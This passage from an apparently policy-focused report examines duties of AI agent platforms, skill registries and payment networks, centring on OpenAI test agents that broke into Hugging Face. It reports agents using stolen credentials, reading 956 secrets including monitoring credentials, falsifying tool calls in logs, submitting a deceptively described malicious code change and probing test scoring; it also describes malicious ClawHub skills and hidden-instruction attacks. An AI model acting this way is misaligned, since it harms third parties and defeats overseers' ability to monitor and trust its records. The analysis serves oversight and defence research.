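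Hugging Face saw much less than OpenAI but acted sooner. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion by combining several signals. Hugging Face also had an advantage, because nobody had a legitimate reason to do what the agents were doing on its servers, whereas attacking software was their assigned work inside OpenAI.

### Why harmful work can look ordinary

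Several other companies handled part of the attack without recognizing it. OpenAI's first statement and later updates list four accounts that the agents used, each on a different outside service, along with public websites for sharing text, capturing web requests and taking screenshots. The agents used those websites roughly as any visitor would, without compromising them, so each site received a few requests that were hard to distinguish from normal traffic.

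The hosting company Modal had a closer view. One of its customers had set up an application that would run code for anyone on the internet, and the agents used it as a base. *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, published by Modal, says that Modal's platform was not breached and that customers have to choose such open access deliberately. Modal offers them controls over logins and network traffic. But this customer had built the application to run strangers' code, so Modal could have known who the customer was without knowing who was using the machine.

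Even the purpose of the attack looked different depending on the evidence available. According to a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. METR, which also had the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. The difference would matter a good deal under a rule that made a platform's duty depend on what an agent was trying to do, though it hardly mattered to Hugging Face's defenders.

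Providers' filters also block legitimate work by mistake. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the filters blocked the logs because they contained real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. METR's investigators had similar trouble with OpenAI's filters until OpenAI turned them off.

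A careful fraudster could divide the work among platforms into tasks that thousands of honest businesses do every day. One agent might compile a list of a company's suppliers from public documents, a second might draft a polite email about a change of bank, and a third, on another platform, might lay out an invoice.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much this division helps the fraudster. Suppose that one job in 10,000 is part of a fraud, and that each of the three steps has some feature ten times as common in frauds as in honest work. A platform that sees only one step should put the chance of fraud at about one in 1,000, which is too low to justify stopping the job. If someone could link the three steps, and the three signals were independent, the odds of fraud would rise by a factor of 1,000 to about one to ten, a probability of about 9 per cent. Most such customers would still be honest,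 but the chance of fraud would be high enough to justify a phone call.

OpenAI and Hugging Face solved their case by pooling information. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the same outside account in its own investigation. Platforms could exchange warnings about stolen credentials or hostile accounts without sharing whole conversations. They would need legal protection to do so, and customers listed by mistake would need a way to be removed.

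### Could platform duties apply inside a laboratory?

Other measures besides the Warner bill would not have covered OpenAI's test. The duties Bouzoukas proposes begin when a marketplace distributes an extension. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing on a system before its release, except for testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents for its own use has no customers to check and nothing to list in a catalogue.

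Schneier on Security asked why prosecutors hadn't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The obstacle is probably intent, because the Act mostly punishes people who knowingly or intentionally gain access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face.

A legislator could instead attach duties to anyone who runs agents with access to tools, whether or not the agents are for sale. A duty to verify customers' identities would still have achieved nothing, since OpenAI was its own customer. An identity check by Hugging Face would have led to the wrong people, because the agents used real users' credentials. Screening out dangerous requests would have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to measure dangerous abilities. A sensible rule would let a laboratory turn off such screening only if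 the laboratory strengthened the barriers around the test.

Logging would have applied, but with complications that a hosted platform could also face. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained falsified tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The examples METR found were small experiments, but a log is weak evidence if the agent can alter what goes into it. Logs are also expensive to read. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate about 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. It relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they made mistakes. For example, one agent in the incident had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reviewer did not clearly identify this as deceptive.

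Monitoring systems also become targets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

Limits on what the agents could reach look more promising. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the harness and instructions that it uses for Codex in ordinary service. The models' tendency to attack outside their assigned targets could fall to less than 1 per cent of its level under the simpler research set-up. OpenAI also tried its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky tool calls before they run, on records from the incident, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are some of the best evidence that the software around a model affects safety, as supporters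 of platform duties have long argued. However, OpenAI has the most to gain from showing that its products are safer than its experiments. The results also concern agents that went astray without anyone asking them to, and a user who wanted an attack could write a different harness.

A duty to stop would most likely have worked if applied on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. By then OpenAI had traced the suspicious activity to a particular test and had the power to end it. OpenAI has since adopted rules under which staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This default suits a laboratory better than a commercial platform. A laboratory can tolerate many more false alarms because pausing a test only delays some research, while pausing a customer's payroll leaves people unpaid.

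Axios reports that, since the OpenAI incident, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own models also broke into real systems during testing before release. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access that METR thinks investigators need, including the ability to search training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. For now, investigators get access only if the company invites them. OpenAI set the scope of METR's work and could remove non-public information from its report, and METR acknowledges that while drafting it considered whether its findings might discourage other companies from letting investigators in. A legal duty to admit investigators would ease that pressure, because a company could no longer respond to a critical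 report by refusing the next investigation.

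## How well have tool registries screened what they list?

The operator of a tool registry can't see what an agent does with a tool, but it can inspect the tool before listing it and remove the listing later. The best-documented attempt to do this is at ClawHub, the skill marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw is open-source software that people run on their own computers, so a harmful skill can often reach the user's files and saved passwords.

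### Hundreds of malicious skills

At first ClawHub checked very little. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), anyone with an instruction file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill. In late January 2026 Koi, a security company, began auditing the whole catalogue. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), published on 1 February, reported that 341 of 2,857 skills, or about 12 per cent, were malicious. One campaign accounted for 335 of them.

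The campaign's skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers. Their instructions required the user to first install an extra program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Twenty-nine had names similar to that of ClawHub's own software, to catch people who mistyped the name.

By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a catalogue of more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the catalogue had nearly quadrupled, so the share fell to about 8 per cent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* also cites a higher count from another security company, Antiy, which by 5 February had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. One account had published 677 of them. A cap on how many skills a new account could publish would have slowed that account considerably, even though nothing distinguished any of the twelve from an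 honest newcomer's account when they opened.

### How the scanning works

After researchers published their findings, ClawHub added a way for users to report suspicious skills, as The Hacker News described. In February it also began scanning skills automatically with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware. VirusTotal (2026) had announced on 2 February, the day after Koi's report, that its software could now read OpenClaw skills. OpenClaw set out the process when it announced the partnership:

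1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into an archive and computes a fingerprint, a short code that identifies exactly those files.
2. It looks up the fingerprint in VirusTotal's database to see whether VirusTotal has already analysed the same archive.
3. If there is no earlier analysis, ClawHub uploads the archive. A language model reads the instructions and any scripts, and reports whether they fetch outside code, touch sensitive data or try to push the agent into unsafe behaviour.
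4. ClawHub approves a benign skill automatically. It puts a warning on a suspicious one but leaves it available, and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
5. It scans every active skill again each day, in case a skill that once looked clean has become malicious.

The fingerprint only helps with files that VirusTotal has seen before, so the decision on a new skill depends largely on the automated reading. No person has to approve anything. OpenClaw said at the time that the system was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can do harm through plain-language instructions that contain no virus.

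ClawHub has since changed its scanning tools. In June it announced a partnership with NVIDIA, which supplies a scanner called SkillSpector. By late November OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed SkillSpector, ClawHub's own ClawScan, and a scanner from Tencent, but no longer listed VirusTotal. ClawScan produces the overall verdict, taking the other findings into account. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that staff can hide a publisher's listings while they investigate, ban accounts, and lift a hold if the scanner was wrong. A banned publisher can appeal.

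### Five skills that passed

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reviewed ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were doing the screening, and found five harmful skills still available. It reports that all five had passed the existing detection tools, although its own details show that one had no verdict.

Three of the five spread password-stealing software for Macs, much as the February campaign had done. The security company JFrog had publicly described one of the three in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May. The other two were financial schemes that relied on the agent. One posed as an adviser on banks and brokerages and steered users to products that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so that he could profit from the launch of a new token. ClawHub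 deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

JFrog's case is the most troubling for a duty to act on notice, because the warning was already public. A registry can only act on warnings it knows about, so whoever drafts such a duty would need to decide whether operators must follow published security research or may wait for a formal complaint.

Even so, the scanning probably reduced the amount of crude malware. Unit 42 found that ClawHub had removed the early campaigns' skills or marked them as malicious. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *ClawHub Security Signals* that on 31 May ClawScan rated 206 of 67,453 skills, or 0.3 per cent, as malicious. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they are describing their own organisations' system. The fall from Koi's 12 per cent is also weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because a researcher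 at Koi checked each of its findings, while ClawScan's verdicts are automated and leave out any malicious skills it missed.

### Copies that outlast the listing

A removed skill may survive on other sites, as well as in the copies people have already installed. In November the security company AIR described a campaign that had been publishing fake versions of popular coding skills since July, each carrying a Windows trojan. The attacker's original account was gone by then, but AIR still counted 487 public code repositories containing the malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies that users of a code-sharing site can make with a click. One of the malicious skills was still listed in a separate skill catalogue, which showed it as having passed three security audits.

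This campaign ran mostly through GitHub and didn't involve ClawHub, but any registry of freely copied files has the same problem. An operator can quickly delete its own listing, but to reach the copies it would have to warn other catalogues as well as the affected users, whom Bouzoukas wants notified. Some registries keep no record of who those users are.

### Who was harmed?

The main counts of malicious skills come from companies that sell protection against them. Koi's report ends by introducing its own scanning tool, and Unit 42's ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products. That list now includes Koi's products, so Koi and Unit 42 are not fully independent. The companies' individual findings are still credible, because they published the evidence and ClawHub acted on it. Their totals deserve more caution, because the companies choose what to call malicious and benefit from a large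 number. Antiy's count on 5 February, for example, was already well above the one Koi reached eleven days later.

These figures count each malicious skill once, however many people it harmed, so they don't measure the number of victims. Downloads are a somewhat better guide, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that one family of malicious skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. But the attackers had first cloned existing skills and added the malicious code later, so some people may have downloaded a harmless version. Attackers in the February campaign also inflated their download figures to rank above legitimate skills. To find out how many people had been harmed, a registry would have to ask users or examine what the skills did on their machines.

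### The MCP Registry and Docker's catalogue

The official MCP Registry attempts much less screening than ClawHub, but it does verify who controls a name. Publishers have to log in to a GitHub account to use a name based on it, and have to prove control of a company's web domain to use a name based on that domain. This prevents a stranger from listing a payment connector under a bank's domain, but not under a domain that resembles it. ClawHub has had more trouble with names. In June, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that publishers there were using misleading ones.

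The registry's maintainers promise little screening beyond names. Under the MCP Registry moderation policy as of May 2026, they remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but leave up servers that are buggy or have security vulnerabilities. Users "should assume minimal-to-no moderation", and the maintainers leave inspecting code to the package registries and downstream catalogues. When they remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted but normally leave the description accessible. Catalogues that copied the entry may then remove it too.

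This division of labour makes some sense, since volunteers can't inspect thousands of programs, but each party can reasonably expect another to do the checking. The package registries do only light checks before publication, and a connector that runs on its maker's own server, like the bookkeeping firm's, never passes through them.

Docker, a company whose software packages programs in isolated containers, runs a more selective MCP catalogue. Publishers submit their servers for review, and Docker builds many of the packages itself from the source code. It signs the packages it builds, so users can confirm they received what Docker built, and publishes a list of their components. Packages built by their publishers also run in containers but lack these assurances. A container limits the damage a bad tool can do to the rest of the machine, but the tool can still misuse any password the user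 gives it, such as the one a payment connector needs.

Curation on this scale means listing far fewer tools, and the quality of a review depends on the reviewer. Reviewers also can't examine the inside of a remote service. But when a business installs only from a curated catalogue, somebody has agreed to check the tools it installs. The official registry doesn't offer that check.

Researchers have started to measure how many of the servers listed in MCP catalogues still work. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) tried to connect to 29 remote servers in the official registry and reached 20. On Smithery, a commercial directory, it reached 56 of 150. The samples are very small, and a server that doesn't answer within five seconds may still work, but the results suggest that maintainers don't quickly remove servers that have stopped working.

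Entries that do work can change after someone has approved them. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the tool descriptions in one MCP registry for 89 days. Models read these descriptions to decide which tool to call. The study found that saving effort by rechecking only the entries that changed most often in the past misses too many changes elsewhere. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text the reviewer saw and periodically rechecking every entry.

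### Independent measurements of ClawHub

University researchers who do not sell scanners have also examined ClawHub. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the catalogue grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in the 91 days to 22 June. Users provided almost no scrutiny, and 78 per cent of the listings had neither a star nor a comment.

The scanners didn't make up for this. Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners (VirusTotal, one that searches code for known patterns, and one that uses a language model) on the 61,990 skills for which all three had given a usable result. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, or 39 per cent, but all three flagged only 446. To find out which scanner was right, two security specialists reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They judged 69 concerning enough to need a human review, which is a broader test than whether a skill is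 malicious.

The language-model scanner caught about 61 per cent of the skills that needed review, VirusTotal 25 per cent and the pattern scanner 22 per cent. Between a quarter and a half of each scanner's flags were unwarranted. Among the skills that no scanner flagged, about 24 per cent needed review. These rates are for a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to ClawHub's records, and may not hold for the whole catalogue.

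Koc and colleagues found similarly little overlap, but they attribute it to the scanners checking for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73 per cent of the skills that ClawScan labelled malicious, while SkillSpector, which checks a skill's instructions for risky permissions and hidden purposes, flagged only 7 per cent of them. Among skills that ClawScan labelled suspicious, SkillSpector flagged a larger share than VirusTotal. These results are a good argument for using several scanners together, but they don't show that the combination is accurate, because ClawScan's verdict was the standard of comparison, and Xiong and Zhang's human reviewers found plenty that all three scanners had missed.

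Having a person review all 24,148 flags at 15 minutes each would take about 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. Reviewers would also have to keep up with new skills, and more than 26,000 of those on the site in June had arrived in March alone. Reviewing only the most-downloaded 1 per cent of skills might be more practical. These roughly 650 skills account for 21 per cent of all downloads, so a few people could protect many users by reading them closely. An attacker who inflated a skill's download count would also make it more likely to be reviewed.

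Skills can also be dangerous because of accidental flaws. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for such flaws in all 48,682 skills that ClawHub listed in March. Many skills rely on other people's software packages. Among those whose packages the researchers could check, about half used a version with a publicly known vulnerability, and in 78 per cent of these cases the vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. A registry could have detected those vulnerabilities with a simple database search at upload.

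It might not have achieved much by doing so, because an agent's input could reach the vulnerable part of the package in only 3 per cent of the affected skills. Flaws in skill authors' own code were rarer but far more dangerous. Li and colleagues confirmed them in 315 skills, and attacked 22 of the flaws in a test environment, succeeding with 21. A registry that warned about every outdated package would make the few hundred warnings that matter hard to spot. ClawHub also asks users to report vulnerabilities in other people's skills to the publisher rather than through its own system.

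| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Skills examined | Skills found | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 2,857 | 341 | Malicious, as confirmed by a researcher |
| 16 February | Koi | Over 10,700 | 824 | Malicious, from continued scanning |
| March | Li and colleagues | 48,682 | 315 | Accidental flaws in the author's own code that an attacker could exploit |
| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | Malicious, according to ClawHub's automated verdict |
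| 22 June | Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 | 24,148 | Flagged by at least one of three scanners |

Outsiders may find it harder to repeat this work. Li and colleagues collected their data from a public archive of ClawHub's skills, but the archive had become inaccessible by the time Xiong and Zhang returned to it in June. The text of users' comments disappeared from the site over the same period. Such an archive can preserve malicious skills after their removal, which is a reason to close it to the public. A law that relied on registries to screen could still require them to give qualified researchers access. Otherwise the evidence on whether screening works would come mainly from registries and security vendors.

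### Malware, fraud and autonomous behaviour

Registries look mostly for tools that deceive or rob the people who install them. ClawHub's audit compares a skill's stated purpose with the permissions it requests and the content of its files. A powerful skill passes if its powers are disclosed and needed for that purpose, which is sensible because most useful skills are powerful. Xiong and Zhang found signs that 58 per cent of the skills they could read run system commands and 57 per cent access the network. OpenAI's agents mainly needed these two abilities to break into Hugging Face, but a registry that refused every skill with signs of either would exclude more than half of the skills in that study.

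Some of the screening comes closer to the problem of autonomous agents. SkillSpector had attached advisories headed "rogue agent" to 1,428 skills and "excessive agency" to 511. Koc and colleagues group "rogue agent" with memory tampering, so it seems to concern skills that make lasting changes to an agent more than agents that misbehave on their own. The advisories don't block anything, and more than a third of the skills with a "rogue agent" advisory still received a clean verdict. ClawHub has also rated a skill malicious because it promoted ways around websites' defences against bots, which could harm others even if the person who installed it was unharmed. A registry can therefore enforce rules that protect third parties, at least when a skill openly advertises the abuse.

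Predicting what an agent will do with an honest tool is much harder. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners, none of which fully observes a skill as it runs. The researchers think that running each skill in a sandbox and watching its behaviour would give the most accurate results, but would be difficult to afford for a whole registry. Even then, each skill would be tested alone on a few tasks, while a deployed agent may combine a dozen skills on tasks the tester did not anticipate.

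Li and colleagues ran a live agent with 200 of the skills that their tools had flagged, and hid hostile instructions in the material the agent had to read. The agent carried out the hidden command in 48.5 per cent of cases. In almost all of these the command ran in the agent's own command line before the skill had started, and it reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5 per cent. Repairing every faulty skill in the registry would therefore have prevented few of the attacks. Li and colleagues recommend changing how the software that runs the agent passes input to skills, which is a job for the maker of that software. Similarly, the bookkeeping firm's payment connector could be free of flaws and pass every check a registry might run, and still send $4,000 to the forger on the agent's instruction.

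## What does the experience of payment processors show?

A tool registry can only refuse to list a tool or remove it later, while card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, together with the banks that use them, can cut off a business's income. Researchers have measured the effects of cutting off sellers of counterfeit drugs and software in this way, and the results are some of the best evidence that pressure on an intermediary can work. But the networks and banks have also cut off lawful businesses that had little chance to object.

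### How a rule travels down the card chain

A card purchase involves at least five parties: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the card network, the merchant, and the merchant's own bank, known as the acquiring bank. Many merchants also use a payment processor, a company that handles transactions on the bank's behalf and may be the only one the merchant ever deals with. When a customer buys something online:

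1. The merchant sends the card details and the price to its acquiring bank, often through a processor.
2. The acquiring bank forwards the request over the card network to the customer's bank.
3. The customer's bank approves or refuses it, taking into account the balance, the country and a code for the merchant's line of business.
4. If the sale goes ahead, the customer's bank sends the money to the acquiring bank, typically about a day later, and the acquiring bank pays the merchant.

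Card networks control merchants mainly through the acquiring banks. Under the rules Mastercard (2025) published in June, an acquiring bank is responsible for every merchant it serves. Rule 5.12.7 forbids any sale that is illegal or that, in Mastercard's "sole discretion", may damage its goodwill or reflect badly on its brand. A bank that submits such sales can owe $200,000 for each merchant. It can pay $2,500 a day instead if it has clear evidence that the practice began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice. Mastercard can also order an audit at the bank's expense and put the merchant on a blacklist that other banks consult.

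Visa makes acquiring banks register merchants in higher-risk lines of business, check them more thoroughly, and certify every quarter that they comply with the law and the programme's requirements. These rules apply even to merchants that have done nothing wrong. *Visa Integrity Risk Program*, a guide from the payment company Nuvei, explains that the "High Integrity Risk" label covers legal types of business that pose an elevated risk without proper controls.

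Fines on this scale give a bank good reason to drop a merchant that is probably honest. Suppose a bank earns $5,000 a year from a small shop. A 2.5 per cent annual chance of a $200,000 fine would cancel out that income, so the bank might close the account even if it thought the shop was very likely innocent. The shop can't ask Mastercard to review the fine; only the bank can, and it has 30 days to do so. Any resolution that Mastercard's chief franchise officer recommends is final.

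### Three banks behind most of the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the stage at which the business behind spam is easiest to disrupt. They collected nearly a billion links from spam emails between August and October 2010 and visited a large sample of the sites. They matched the sites selling drugs, replica luxury goods or software to 45 sales programmes. A programme typically supplies the shop, the goods and the payment handling, while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission.

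The researchers then tried to buy goods from the main programmes. Of 120 attempts, 76 produced a payment authorisation, and the card issuer's records identified the acquiring bank each time. There were only 13 banks, and three of them handled payments for more than 95 per cent of the advertised goods, weighted by spam volume.

The banks were a good target because they were hard to replace as well as few in number. Domain registration was also concentrated, with a single Russian registrar holding almost 40 per cent of the advertised web addresses, but a spammer could buy a new address for under a dollar. A new merchant account took days or weeks to set up, and the researchers found no middleman who would provide one in less than five days. They kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but the researchers saw only one bank they hadn't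 seen before.

The 95 per cent figure is a share of spam, not of sales, and covers only Visa. It also assumes that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, which was true of the sites tested, with two exceptions. These weaknesses probably don't change the result, because the gap between banks and the other suppliers is so large. The study couldn't show what sellers would do if the banks dropped them, because hardly anyone had systematically tried cutting them off.

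### What sellers did after complaints

Brand owners soon began to use the card networks against sellers of counterfeits. Under agreements that the White House helped broker in 2010, a brand owner could buy a counterfeit online and send the evidence to the card network. The network would trace the merchant's acquiring bank and tell it to deal with the merchant or face fines. In 2011 Visa also classified online pharmacies as high-risk and raised the fines for illegal sales.

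In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 drug programmes and 15 software programmes over about two years. Their 429 successful orders went through 30 banks, and they obtained details of about 170 complaints. With few exceptions, a merchant account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

Stopping the sellers was harder than shutting down their accounts. The table shows the outcome of the researchers' next order from a programme after one of its accounts stopped being used.

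| Result of the next order | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Succeeded through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. They also seem to have made software sellers more likely to stop operating, though the 38 per cent figure is based on only six of 16 accounts. Drug sellers were no more likely to stop after a complaint than without one. One small drug programme, PharmCash, lost accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia, opened new ones at the same two banks, lost those too, and moved to two banks in China.

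Changing banks was expensive, so these percentages don't measure how much trade recovered. Banks that accept high-risk merchants commonly hold back a tenth of the revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller whose account closes can lose all the money held back, which exceeded $1 million in many cases. The seller also makes no card sales until it finds another bank.

The software campaign did more damage because a major manufacturer targeted every programme it could find and pursued each new account as it opened, so a bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately. In late November 2011 one programme told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all the software programmes had closed. Some of the disruption came instead from a financial crisis that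 month involving a Latvian bank that several of the programmes used.

Other sellers found ways round the complaints. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products but went on selling counterfeits of other brands, since only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it. Some drug programmes replaced branded pills with generic versions. Others tried to screen out investigators by telephoning new customers or asking for identity documents. This also put off real buyers, and one spammer complained that only about 10 per cent of his orders were now going through.

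Sellers also began to disguise their sales. In 2010 close to 90 per cent of the drug purchases carried the correct business code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70 per cent carried a false one, such as a grocery shop's. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. The networks' rules therefore made the remaining trade harder to see, although banks quickly closed disguised accounts once they knew about them. Sellers who tried PayPal or Bitcoin apparently had little success.

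### Operation Choke Point

The US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point in 2013 to stop fraudulent merchants from taking money out of consumers' bank accounts. It investigated the banks and processors that gave the merchants access to those accounts, and sent more than 50 subpoenas. In January 2014 Four Oaks, a North Carolina bank, agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle the first case.

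Prosecutors chose which banks to investigate, and the banks decided which customers to drop. A 2011 article from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the banks' regulators, had listed types of merchant it associated with higher risk. The list included both scams and legal businesses such as payday lenders, gun and ammunition sellers, tobacco shops and dating services. Licensed payday lenders lost accounts, and some gun dealers said they had too. The number of closures the operation caused is still disputed, because banks rarely give reasons and had other grounds for avoiding these customers. An internal Justice Department review found in 2015 that the department's lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders.

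A bank could challenge a subpoena in court, but a merchant had nothing comparable to challenge because, on paper, its bank had made an ordinary business decision. The FDIC withdrew its list in July 2014, and payday lenders sued the regulators that year. The Justice Department declared the operation over in August 2017. The lenders settled with the FDIC in 2019, without compensation, after it acknowledged that some employees had acted inconsistently with its policies. In August 2025, President Trump ordered bank regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a reason to discourage it from serving lawful customers.

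### Pornhub

On 4 December 2020, a *New York Times* column by Nicholas Kristof described videos of rape and child sexual abuse on Pornhub, which at the time let anyone upload pornography. Six days later, Mastercard ended card payments on the site, saying its own investigation had found unlawful content, and Visa suspended them. Within days, Pornhub removed every video from uploaders whose identity it hadn't verified, which was most of its catalogue.

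Pornhub had announced some restrictions before the card networks acted, so the networks don't deserve all the credit for the changes. But the threat to its payments probably explains much of why Pornhub moved so quickly. Child abuse is also the kind of harm for which a quick and broad response is easiest to defend. The response also hurt performers who had proved their identity and sold their own lawful videos through the site. They lost their card income there and could not appeal to Visa or Mastercard.

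Visa later resumed payments for some of the parent company's other sites, which carried professionally made material. In 2021 Mastercard introduced rules for all adult sites. Banks had to certify that a site verified the age and identity of everyone shown, reviewed material before publication and dealt with complaints within seven business days. Unlike the sudden withdrawal of payments, these rules gave sites a standard they could meet. Pornhub survived the loss of card payments because most of its visitors watched for free and advertisers paid. Visa and Mastercard also cut off its advertising business in August 2022, after a US judge allowed a victim's lawsuit against Visa to proceed.

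### Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, publicly urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve then removed some adult games from Steam, the largest shop for PC games, and banned material that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. itch.io, a smaller shop popular with independent developers, hid every work tagged as adult from its search and browsing pages.

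It is hard to say who made the decision. Mastercard said on 1 August that it hadn't evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had declined to talk to it directly and had spoken to the processors and their banks. Valve said the processors had rejected its policy of selling any legal game, citing Rule 5.12.7. Both accounts could be true, because the rule covers harm to Mastercard's brand as well as illegal sales, so a cautious processor could demand the removal of a lawful game without an order from Mastercard.

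itch.io's response affected many works that nobody had complained about, including free ones that involved no payment at all, and it gave their creators no notice. A developer could ask the shop to reconsider, but the shop was following its processors' demands. If Mastercard never imposed a fine, there was also nothing for a bank to submit for review. itch.io restored free adult works to its search pages about a week later and began looking for other processors for the paid ones. Steam lost PayPal as a payment option in many currencies after one of PayPal's banks stopped handling its sales.

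### Payment credentials for AI agents

The card networks have begun to apply similar controls to AI agents. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. It registers each agent and issues it a token, a substitute card number that only that agent can use, within limits the cardholder has approved. Visa announced a similar service, Intelligent Commerce, the same month, and added the Trusted Agent Protocol in October. Under that protocol, an agent signs its requests to an online shop with a cryptographic key, and the shop can check the signature to confirm that Visa has approved the agent.

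These schemes can establish which agent is paying, whether the cardholder authorised it, and whether the purchase is within the agreed limits. The law firm FBT Gibbons notes that the networks apply such conditions before any merchant sees the request. A network could therefore block a misbehaving agent at every shop that requires the network's credential. FBT Gibbons also points out that "trust infrastructure still decides who gets through," so a network could exclude a harmless agent too.

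For now, an agent may be able to avoid the schemes by typing its user's ordinary card number into a web page. The courts will partly decide whether a shop can keep such agents out. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. FBT Gibbons reports that an appeals court suspended the order while it considers the case.

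Many of the harms from agents involve no card payment. The bookkeeping firm's malicious connector leaks invoices without buying anything, and an agent can delete a company's files the same way. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. The forged $4,000 invoice does involve a payment, but the money goes by bank transfer, so a card credential is irrelevant. Even if the supplier took cards, the payment would pass the scheme's checks, because a registered agent would be acting for the right customer within its limits. The scheme would help only if the firm had restricted which businesses the agent could pay.

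### How far does the parallel hold?

Two networks dominate the card system, and each can set rules for thousands of banks and fine those that ignore them. There may be few enough agent platforms to regulate, but no private body has similar power over them. The developers of the leading models come closest. A law could bind agent platforms as the networks' contracts bind banks, but only within its own jurisdiction, whereas Visa's rules reached banks in Azerbaijan and Mauritius.

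Replacing an agent platform is probably much easier than replacing a bank. Spam sellers who lost a bank faced weeks of applications and the loss of the tenth of their revenue that it had held back. A customer who loses a platform account may have to rebuild some connections, but it has no held-back income to lose and may be able to run the same agent on its own machines. In this respect, platforms seem more like the web addresses in *Click Trajectories* than the banks, and it would be hard for them to meet Kraakman's condition about market alternatives. A surety bond like the one Werbach proposes would give a dishonest customer something to lose, but only if it were compulsory.

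Complaints against counterfeiters worked partly because the offence was easy to prove. A brand owner knows which shops it has authorised, and a test purchase costing a few tens of dollars is enough to identify the seller's bank. Security researchers can test a malicious skill in a similar way by installing it on a spare computer, but outsiders cannot test a fraudster's private agent. A complaints system modelled on the card networks' would therefore suit marketplaces for agent tools better than platforms that run customers' agents.

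A spam business also needs steady payments from strangers. At one large online pharmacy that McCoy and colleagues had studied earlier, more than 95 per cent of revenue came through card networks. An attacker using an agent, by contrast, may need only one successful run, and the profit may arrive as a bank transfer or stolen data without passing through the agent platform.

People who sell attacks need regular income. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied services that knock websites offline for a fee and found that payment interventions could limit what they did and make accepting payments riskier. McCoy co-supervised that work and co-wrote both spam studies, which means much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers. If criminals began renting out harmful agents in the same way, their payment accounts might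 be a better target than the platforms that run the agents.

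## What does the experience of domain registrars show?

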